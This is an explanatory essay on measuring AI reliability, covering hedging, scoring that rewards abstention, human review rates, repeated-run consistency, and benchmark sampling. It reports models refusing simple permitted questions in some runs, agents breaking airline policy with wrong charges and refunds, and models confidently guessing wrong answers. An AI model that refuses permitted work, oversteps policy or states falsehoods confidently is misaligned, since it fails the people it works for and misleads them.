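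Most chatbot users never see a confidence percentage and can judge how sure the chatbot is only from its wording. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues asked five models with downloadable weights 142 factual questions, each once in full and once without the detail that identifies its subject. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters then recorded whether each answer contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

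About 75% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time, so hedging predicted errors, but only weakly (AUROC 0.56). When the identifying detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer on about a third of prompts and guessed on the rest. These guesses were wrong 52% of the time, and the wrong ones contained hedges about as often as wrong answers to complete questions did. Only 27 of the 471 guesses mentioned an assumption or the missing context.

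These figures may make the models look slightly worse than they were, because the raters did not count weak hedges such as "likely" as hedges. The study also included none of the leading commercial models.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on five criteria. One criterion, transparency, includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limitations. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation about the more sensitive topics.

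The chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also gave a single answer for the United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations, and left out caveats needed for accuracy. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots make these errors in general. But an old benefit rate presented as the current one looks like a correct answer, so a reader has no reason to check it.

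### Abstention and the reward for guessing

A system can also abstain, which means declining to answer or asking for more information. Abstaining takes some of the user's time but doesn't give them a wrong answer to rely on. An abstention earns no credit under plain accuracy scoring.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models state falsehoods so confidently partly because benchmarks reward guessing. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score 0, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favoring models that guess. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

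Even researchers who study the habit of treating an abstention as a failure find it hard to avoid. Sadi and colleagues planned to count requests for clarification as abstentions, but both of their raters marked many of these requests as wrong answers. Because the raters made the same mistake, they agreed closely, and the team noticed the problem only when it audited the labels, 247 of which it changed.

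Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how much a mistake costs. The evaluator picks a confidence threshold *t* and states it in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. For a model with a probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

***p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)**

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above the threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2 points.) With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% likely to be right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. At 70% it loses an average of 0.2 points, so it should abstain.

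Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right, while another abstains on 40 and gets 55 of the other 60 right. The first is more accurate, by 60% to 55%. But if each correct answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 3, the first scores 60 − 40 × 3 = −60, while the second scores 55 − 5 × 3 = 40.

Two real models showed a similar pattern on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the paper, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

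The team also tested a simple way to reduce errors in four models that were leading in late 2025. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This cut errors in all four but also lowered accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the researchers put the scoring rule in the prompt, the method improved every model's score at every penalty they tried.

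Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompt stated the rule. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the job. If a correct answer saves an expense clerk $5 of work and a wrong one costs $45, the penalty should be 9 and the threshold 90%. Both should be much lower for a film recommender. An operator who knows these costs can rescore published results if the benchmark reports wrong answers and abstentions separately.

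*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark published by the company Artificial Analysis, tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly.

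A different model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, so Gemini 4 Carbon answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly. The most accurate model therefore gave well over twice as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, the same Claude results would score 79 − 12 × 9 = −29, although the model might have abstained more often if the prompt had stated that penalty.

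Accuracy and hallucination rate also had different leaders earlier in the year. Around April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, Grok 4.20 as the one with the lowest hallucination rate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the one with the best net score. A low hallucination rate does not by itself make a model useful, because a model can achieve one by declining almost every question. Around September, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

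### The reviewer's arithmetic

Most operators rely on people to find errors that a system's own signals do not reveal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation.

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 outputs, 50 of which contain errors. The reviewer catches 40 of the 50 (80%) and misses 10, but also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 correct outputs (10%). Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, point to real errors.

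In general, with error rate *e*, detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*,

**share of flags that are true = *e* × *d* ÷ (*e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*)**

If the system improves and the reviewer doesn't change, this share falls:

| Accuracy | Errors in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 47% |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
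| 99% | 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.8% |

Users are better off in each row than in the one above, because the reviewer misses fewer errors. But review becomes less efficient. At 99% accuracy somebody has to investigate about 13 flags to find one error, and at 99.9% about 126. A manager may then decide that review is no longer worth the money, or the reviewer may start to dismiss doubts that are nearly always unfounded.

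The flags show only the errors that the reviewer caught, so the operator cannot calculate the detection rate from them alone. To estimate how many errors the reviewer missed, a second person can carefully check a random sample of the outputs that passed. In the first example, 865 outputs passed and 10 of them were wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain only about one error. Planting realistic errors among the outputs, as in a test of containment, gives an answer faster.

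### How often people catch errors

People tend to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. Measurements of its size vary widely. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Skitka and colleagues gave people a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. The participants missed 55% of the events that the aid failed to report and followed its wrong advice almost every time. They did worse than people with no aid.

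*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found much less deference to AI advice in an experiment comparing people at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public. Participants identified aircraft with the help of a guide, and some then saw AI advice that contradicted their answer. They followed that advice and switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

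The difference may arise partly because the aircraft spotters gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while a clerk who opens a finished draft sees the AI's work first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. The aircraft experiment also measured only whether people accepted bad advice, not whether they noticed problems that the AI had failed to mention.

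The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they had a favorable view of AI. An explanation from the AI doesn't necessarily help. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

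Some evidence suggests that professionals are more careful. A 2025 review of explainable AI, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not detect the bias had experts do tasks from their own field. Where experts did show it on such tasks, the evidence for it was much weaker. A detection rate from an online experiment may therefore underestimate how often experienced clerks catch errors, but thirteen studies of different tasks are not enough to estimate by how much.

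Whether vigilance falls as AI systems improve is harder to test directly, but people do get worse at finding things as those things become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments that showed this by varying how often a target appeared. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items contained one. A 95% accurate system makes errors 5% of the time, so its errors are half as common as those targets.

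Pooling several reviewers' judgments reduced misses in almost every condition, but not in the one where individuals missed more than half of the errors. A majority vote makes whichever answer is more common among individuals even more likely to be the group's answer. If each of three independent reviewers misses an error 55% of the time, a majority of them will miss it 57% of the time.

These experiments varied the frequency of targets rather than the quality of an AI system, but a reviewer's targets are errors, which also become rarer when a system improves. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 95% to 98%, and the reviewer's detection rate drops from 80% to 40% because errors are rarer. In 1,000 outputs, the reviewer used to miss 10 of 50 errors and now misses 12 of 20, so slightly more errors go undetected even though the model is more accurate.

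A larger improvement in accuracy would outweigh any loss of vigilance. If the new model were 99.5% accurate, it would make 5 errors in 1,000. Even if the reviewer caught none of them, that would be fewer than the 10 that used to go undetected. The improvement is large enough if the new model's error rate is lower than the old model's rate of undetected errors. Checking this requires a measured detection rate for the old system, which few operators have.

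People may also lose the skill to recognize errors. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* summarizes "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial automation. Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people to monitor a process passively, which they do badly, and weakens the abilities they need when the automation fails. An expense clerk who has not worked out an allowance by hand for two years may no longer notice when one is wrong.

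### Outputs that a program can check

People don't need to watch for errors in some kinds of output. A proof assistant, for example, is a program that checks whether each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. It rejects a proof with a faulty step and accepts every complete, valid one. Its detection rate is practically 100% and its false alarm rate is zero, so all of its flags are correct, however rare errors become.

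A low score may not mean that a system is unreliable if its errors can be detected automatically. If an AI system finds a valid proof in only one attempt out of 50, a proof checker can discard the other 49 before a mathematician reads them. The score then helps predict the computing bill, but not how many false theorems will be accepted.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In some proof languages, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, so a statement that involves subtraction can be true for an irrelevant reason. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so checking it is much easier than reading the whole proof.

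Few tasks have such a complete test. Software tests find only the faults they trigger. A program can confirm that a cited court case exists but may not be able to judge whether the case supports the argument. Operators sometimes use another language model as the checker, but that model can also make errors, possibly the same ones as the system it checks. *Trusting the Tool* examines the related danger that a model looking for security flaws in code will rely too much on another analysis tool's assurances. If it does, the two checks together catch fewer flaws than independent checks would.

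The expense assistant falls in between. A program can compare every hotel allowance the assistant quotes with the table in the company's rules and catch nearly every wrong figure, including the €140 that a clerk would probably overlook. The program can't tell whether a dinner was really a business meeting, so the clerk still has to judge those claims without reference answers to check against.

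## Repeated runs, and whether more accurate systems are more reliable

The best way to handle errors that reviewers and programs miss depends partly on whether the system repeats them. A second attempt may be enough if the expense assistant misjudges a claim once and then gets it right, but not if it makes the same mistake every time. Running each benchmark item once can't show whether an error will recur, so some evaluators run every item several times and count the successes in more than one way.

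### Scoring repeated runs

Three scores summarize repeated runs of the same tasks:

- **pass@1** is the chance that a single run of a task succeeds, averaged over all tasks. Headline accuracy is normally an estimate of it.
- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds, again averaged over all tasks.
- **pass^k** (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed, averaged in the same way.

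Pass@k suits tasks like programming, where software tests can pick out an attempt that works. In customer service, every customer needs the right result the first time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced pass^k for agents that do this kind of work.

To estimate the scores, an evaluator runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, the estimates for that task are

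**pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)**

**pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)**

Suppose an agent succeeds on five of six runs. Of the 15 ways to choose four of those runs, 5 avoid the failure, so pass^4 is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Pass@4 is 100%, because any four runs include a success. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 48%, and on average this shortcut overstates pass^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that the corresponding shortcut for pass@k consistently underestimates it.

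### Two agents with the same accuracy

Two hypothetical agents both succeed on 90% of single runs. Agent Fixed fails the same tenth of its tasks on every run and succeeds on the rest. Agent Random has a one-in-ten chance of failing each task on each run.

| | Agent Fixed | Agent Random |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
| pass@4 | 90% | 99.99% |
| pass^4 | 90% | 65.6% |
| Success after one retry of each failure | 90% | 99% |
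| Success by majority vote of three runs | 90% | 97.2% |
| Success after excluding the tasks it always fails | 100% | 90% (there are none) |

An operator can make Agent Fixed more reliable by excluding the tasks it fails, provided that those tasks share a recognizable feature. Retries and votes don't help, because the agent makes the same mistake each time. They work well for Agent Random, but a retry helps only if somebody notices the failure and can undo its effects. Voting requires outputs that a program can compare before the agent acts, so an agent that pays refunds would have to vote on the payment first and then make it once.

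These agents are the two extremes, because an agent whose pass@1 is *a* must have a pass^k between *a*ᵏ (Agent Random) and *a* (Agent Fixed). *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^k by pass@1. With *k* = 4, Agent Fixed scores 1 on this measure and Agent Random scores 0.73.

Pass^k measures success on repeated runs of the same task, not on a series of different tasks. Both agents have the same 65.6% chance of making no mistakes on four different tasks drawn at random from a large pool. But if an employee files the same kind of claim every month, Agent Fixed would either always get it right or always get it wrong, while Agent Random would get it wrong about once in ten months.

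### How consistent agents are in practice

τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop, with 115 tasks, and for an airline, with 50. A language model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change records in a database, and has to follow a written policy. At the end, a program compares the database with the only correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. When an evaluator reruns a task, the customer's goal stays the same but the conversation takes a different course, much as it would if several customers made the same request.

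The best agent in the original test, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Its pass^8 would have been only 2% if it had failed at random, and 61% if it had always failed the same tasks. The agent therefore completed some tasks almost every time but was unpredictable on many others.

Later agents in other kinds of work also succeed consistently on some tasks and inconsistently on others. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a strong agent that used GPT-5 to operate a computer completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% every time, so its results varied on roughly two tasks in five. The researchers attribute such variation to randomness during execution, changes in the agent's behavior and ambiguous instructions. Variation caused by ambiguous instructions is partly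 the task's fault, since an agent may reasonably read them in different ways.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five reruns of 87 benchmark tasks with an agent based on Anthropic's Sonnet. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. About a quarter of the variation in the recorded scores came from which run the benchmark happened to save. On one set of 50 tasks, Sonnet's results varied from run to run on 46% of the tasks, and an OpenAI model's results varied on 18%.

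### Humanity's First Exam

Many of these tasks are long or difficult, so some failures are expected. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, built a benchmark of 544 prompts to test whether leading models also fail on things that most people find easy. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

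The team began with 321 "seed" prompts, each of which tests a single skill, such as counting objects, reading a chart or obeying a formatting rule. For each seed, it wrote four variants that changed details like names, order or layout but kept the skill and difficulty the same. A seed and its variants form a family. Six seeds dropped out at this stage. Four people then tried each remaining seed without tools, and the team kept the 251 seeds that at least three people solved. An audit removed another 115 families for faults such as ambiguous wording or a wrong reference answer. The team then dropped one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four prompts.

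Eighteen models each attempted every prompt six times, also without tools, and one of Google's Gemini models graded the answers. The main score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
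| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but 80.5% to 92.4% when every attempt in a family had to succeed. All five had a family pass@4 of 100%, so each could solve at least something in every family. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on single attempts but by 29 points on family pass^4. Part of that gap came from Claude Opus 5.5 refusing to answer in 1.6% of runs, which lowered its score by 4.4 points.

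A drop over 16 attempts is partly arithmetic. A model that is right 97.8% of the time and fails at random has a 70% chance of succeeding 16 times in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that because it failed the same few prompts nearly every time. It solved 97.9% of prompts at least once in four attempts and 97.5% every time, so it behaved much like Agent Fixed. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite solved 83.6% at least once but only 52.6% every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest came from prompts it failed only sometimes.

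The consistent failures would still be hard to exclude in practice. When one of the top 12 models failed in a family, it usually failed only one of the four prompts and solved the other three on every attempt. Models from different companies often failed the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt but had little trouble with the other three. An operator who knew that a model had failed that prompt could not have inferred that it was bad at spatial reasoning in general, or predicted which similar request it would fail next.

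About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In many cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, even though a key detail was different. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the errors. A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

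More reasoning before answering helped mainly on text tasks. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

These scores don't measure everyday error rates, because the benchmark leaves out tasks that all the screening models solved every time. The team kept a seed only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and it filtered the variants in a similar way with seven models. GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate of 2.2% therefore applies to simple tasks that an earlier model had failed, and its rate on ordinary simple requests is presumably lower. Since one failure was enough to keep a prompt, the benchmark also includes prompts that models fail only occasionally, which may make models look less consistent than they usually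 are.

The filter may have affected some companies' models more than others. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team finished writing the prompts, but they may share weaknesses with their predecessors. Of the seven models in the filter, three were Google's, three were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's, so the benchmark could be slightly easier for OpenAI's newer models.

Individual volunteers were right 90.8% of the time on the seeds in the final benchmark, which is lower than the single-attempt score of any of the top 12 models. Kelly and colleagues attribute all of these mistakes to the people, not the prompts. Nobody tested how often a person would get 16 answers right in a row, so the study can't show whether the best models are less consistent than people. People also did best on visual tasks, where the models did worst.

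### The Princeton study

Consistency is only one part of how dependably an agent behaves. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared the safety practices of industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car making, and found four concerns common to all of them:

- **Consistency:** the system behaves the same way when someone repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** it keeps working when conditions change.
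- **Predictability:** its confidence indicates whether it will succeed.
- **Safety:** its failures do limited harm.

The Princeton team offers twelve measures of behavior as a practical first step. It does not try to estimate reliability in the engineering sense, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure for an AI agent, which tasks the agent will face, or under what conditions it will operate.

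The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The hardest questions involve long plans with many intermediate actions, according to *Benchmark*, a page on the study's website. The other benchmark was the airline part of τ-bench. The team used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest.

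Each agent did every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model, GPT-4o, then read the records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious the violations were.

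| Measure | What it compares or counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Consistency* | | |
| Outcome | Success or failure across five runs | Low, with little progress |
| Mix of actions | Types of action across runs | Fairly high |
| Order of actions | Sequence of actions across runs | Lower than for the mix |
| Resources | Cost, time and similar quantities across runs | Low, especially on GAIA |
| *Robustness* | | |
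| Faults | Accuracy with and without tool failures | Near the maximum for most models |
| Environment | Accuracy with changed and normal data formats | Near the maximum for most models |
| Wording | Accuracy with reworded and original instructions | Varies widely, with modest gains |
| *Predictability* | | |
| Calibration | Stated confidence and success rate | Clearly better in recent models |
| Discrimination | Confidence on successes and on failures | Better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
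| Brier score | Confidence and outcome on each task | Better on τ-bench |
| *Safety* | | |
| Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | Clearly better in recent models |
| Harm | Severity of the violations | Mostly low to moderate |

The formula for outcome consistency uses *p*, the share of a task's runs that succeed:

**outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²**

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or if all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. The team designed the measure this way to separate consistency from accuracy, so an agent that fails every run gets a perfect score. With only five runs, the formula somewhat overstates the consistency of inconsistent agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but it will average 0.2.

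Each robustness measure is a ratio, with a maximum of 1:

**robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy**

If rewording the instructions lowers an agent's accuracy from 80% to 72%, it scores 0.9.

The safety score has the same form as the formula for expected harm:

**safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × mean severity of violations)**

Low severity has a weight of 0.25, medium 0.5 and high 1. An agent that does something disastrous on 1% of its tasks and is otherwise harmless would still score 0.99 on safety. The researchers therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions.

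Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the fixed tools and narrow choice of actions in τ-bench make consistent behavior easier. On GAIA, an agent that reads a reworded question slightly differently may start a different web search.

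*Key Findings*, part of the Princeton group's online results tracker, reports that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. It attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem and not always choosing the same one. Agents also tended to use the same kinds of action on every run, but in a different order.

Predictability improved unevenly. Calibration improved most in Anthropic's models, but every agent was still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination on τ-bench improved from a low starting point, but most models' confidence still gave no useful indication of which tasks had failed. On GAIA, some of the newest models had worse discrimination than older ones, even though their average confidence was closer to their success rate.

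On safety, each company's most capable models broke the fewest rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Serious violations were rare, but the researchers note that even a few could rule out an agent for high-stakes work.

The good results for robustness to faults may reflect a mild test. The researchers gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault. According to their published pseudocode, the software then retried a faulty call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If so, only about 2% of calls would have left the agent with an error to handle.

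*Claw-Eval* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which up to 60% of calls failed or were slow. The agents could still usually complete a task in at least one of three runs (pass@3 hardly changed), but they succeeded in all three much less often (pass^3 fell sharply).

### Limits of the Princeton study

The study's two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and one had just 26 tasks, so a single task changes accuracy on it by almost 4 points. The researchers used one scaffold for each benchmark and acknowledge that others could give very different results. They also warn that a language model's judgments of safety may be unreliable. The study tested none of the models in the table for Humanity's First Exam, so it doesn't directly measure how consistent the leading agents of late 2026 are.

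The researchers turned off random sampling where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. The reasoning models lacked this setting, so the researchers ran them with their defaults. Some of the difference in consistency between models may therefore come from these sampling settings.

How to combine the measures is also debatable. Two robustness measures make up two ninths of the overall score, and most models were already near the maximum on both, which limits how much the score can improve over time. Agents also score higher for taking the same actions on every run. This consistency helps an auditor, but an agent that finds another route when the first is blocked may be more useful. Rabanser and colleagues accept that operators may want to weight the measures differently or leave some out. They regard variety as an advantage in a brainstorming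 tool, for example.

In *New Paper*, an article about an earlier draft with 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%. Readers later found a mistake in the draft's stated calculation, so these figures may differ from the final ones. According to the article, the team chose its measures before running the experiments so that its expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice.

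### Does high accuracy make the other measures redundant?

One could object that these measures will stop mattering as AI systems become more capable. An agent with 100% accuracy succeeds every time, so it is perfectly consistent and can truthfully state complete confidence in every answer.

The objection does not depend on perfection. Since pass^k can't be lower than accuracy to the power *k*, and outcome consistency has a similar lower limit, inconsistency has to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%:

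| Accuracy | Lowest possible pass^4 | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65.6% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 96.1% | 0.96 |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.996 |

The Brier score behaves similarly. An agent that is 99% accurate and always states 99% confidence has a Brier score of about 0.01, which is nearly perfect, even though its stated confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. The Princeton measures are therefore less independent of accuracy than their designers intended, at least when accuracy is high.

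Humanity's First Exam also supports the objection. Ranking its 18 models by single-attempt accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by family pass^4, with only two pairs of neighbors swapping places. Someone choosing the most consistent model could have relied on single-attempt accuracy alone, but would have needed the repeated runs to learn how consistent it was.

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection is correct for perfectly accurate agents but matters little in practice. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic benchmarks, and researchers keep designing harder ones. Two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can still differ as Agent Fixed and Agent Random do. An agent can also be highly accurate on a benchmark but do much worse after small changes to its inputs.

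The point about harder benchmarks is weak, because a new test does not make a company's own work harder. If an agent gets 99.9% of real expense claims right, the company has little need to know the agent's GAIA score. The rest of the reply is stronger, but how much it matters depends on the job. The researchers themselves say that 90% accuracy with unpredictable failures may be good enough for an assistant whose work a person reviews, but not for an agent that acts alone.

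Rabanser and colleagues would stop worrying about agents doing high-stakes autonomous work if the agents' accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%, but they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that. They acknowledge that agents would reach 100% in about three years if the trend in reliability scores continued linearly. They don't expect this, because they think that going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, though they present this as an expectation rather than a finding. The right threshold also depends on the largest loss that one error can cause, so it varies by job.

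High accuracy guarantees consistent outcomes, but not good discrimination or mild errors, so it does not make all twelve measures redundant. If an agent handles a million claims with 99.9% accuracy and a clerk checks the 10,000 it is least confident about, the clerk could find nearly all of the 1,000 errors or only about 10, depending on how well the agent's confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones.

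Accuracy under one set of conditions also does not guarantee accuracy under another. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares agents' performance on ordinary tasks with their performance on the same tasks when their surroundings contain hazards. The five models with the highest scores on the ordinary tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3% on versions that combined hazards. The five with the lowest scores lost about half as many points, although their lower starting scores also left less room to fall.

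Each of the 13 models that made four attempts at each task lost more from tasks it could no longer solve at all than from inconsistency, meaning tasks it now solved only sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved 93% of the ordinary tasks in a single attempt, but with the hazards it solved only 44% even when it had four attempts. Rerunning the ordinary tasks any number of times would not have revealed this weakness. The ranking also changed, with GPT-6 Astra rising from fifth place to first.

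## Which tasks a score speaks for

Hazards change a task's surroundings, but the tasks people bring to a system can also differ from those on a benchmark. Before an operator can treat a benchmark's error rate as an estimate of the error rate in actual use, somebody has to describe the target population, meaning all the tasks the reliability claim covers. For the expense assistant, that might be every expense claim the company's employees will submit next year. The operator then needs to know how the benchmark's developers chose its items, which kinds of task in the population those items cover, and how much weight each kind has in the average.

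### Random, convenient and difficult samples

In a random sample, every task in the population has a known chance of selection. If a company draws 400 claims at random from last year's 50,000 and the assistant gets 95% of them right, it would probably have got 95% of all 50,000 right, within a margin of error. The score is weaker evidence about next year's claims, because the rules may change and employees may travel to different places.

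A convenience sample consists of items that were easy to get, such as old exam questions. Its score gives the accuracy on those items. Anyone who wants to extend the score to other tasks has to argue that the items resemble those tasks in every way that affects performance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a language model's score would not predict how well it handles larger ones.

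Some benchmarks consist of deliberately difficult items. Humanity's First Exam, for example, left out tasks that all its screening models solved every time. Difficult items are useful for finding weaknesses and for comparing strong systems, since a question that every system answers correctly can't distinguish between them. But they don't measure a system's error rate across the whole population of tasks. That rate is probably lower if the difficult items came from the same population and are also unusually hard for that system.

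An evaluator can oversample difficult items and still estimate overall accuracy by weighting each kind of item by how common it is. Suppose 2% of a company's claims involve foreign tax rules. A random sample of 400 claims would contain only about eight of them, too few to measure accuracy on them precisely. The evaluator could instead draw 100 tax claims and 300 others at random, calculate the accuracy for each group, and give the tax claims a weight of 2% in the average. Statisticians call this method stratified sampling.

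### Reweighting a score

The same calculation can adapt a published result to a different mix of tasks:

**accuracy in use = Σ (share of each kind of task in use × accuracy on that kind)**

Two invented systems show how much the mix can matter:

| | Accuracy on easy tasks | Accuracy on hard tasks | Overall if 80% are easy | Overall if 40% are easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System F | 99% | 70% | 93.2% | 81.6% |
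| System G | 95% | 80% | 92.0% | 86.0% |

System F's error rate rises from 6.8% to 18.4% even though the system itself has not changed. System F would rank first on a benchmark where 80% of the items are easy, but a company with mostly hard tasks would get fewer errors from System G.

To do this calculation, a reader needs the accuracy for each kind of task and the mix of tasks in use. The benchmark's publisher can supply the accuracies, the number of items used to measure each one, and definitions clear enough for operators to sort their own tasks. The mix usually has to come from the operator's records. If the publisher gives only System F's overall accuracy of 93.2%, the system could be getting every easy task right and 66% of the hard ones, or every hard task right and 91.5% of the easy ones. When the share of easy tasks falls to 40%, its accuracy could be anywhere from 79.6% to 96.6%.

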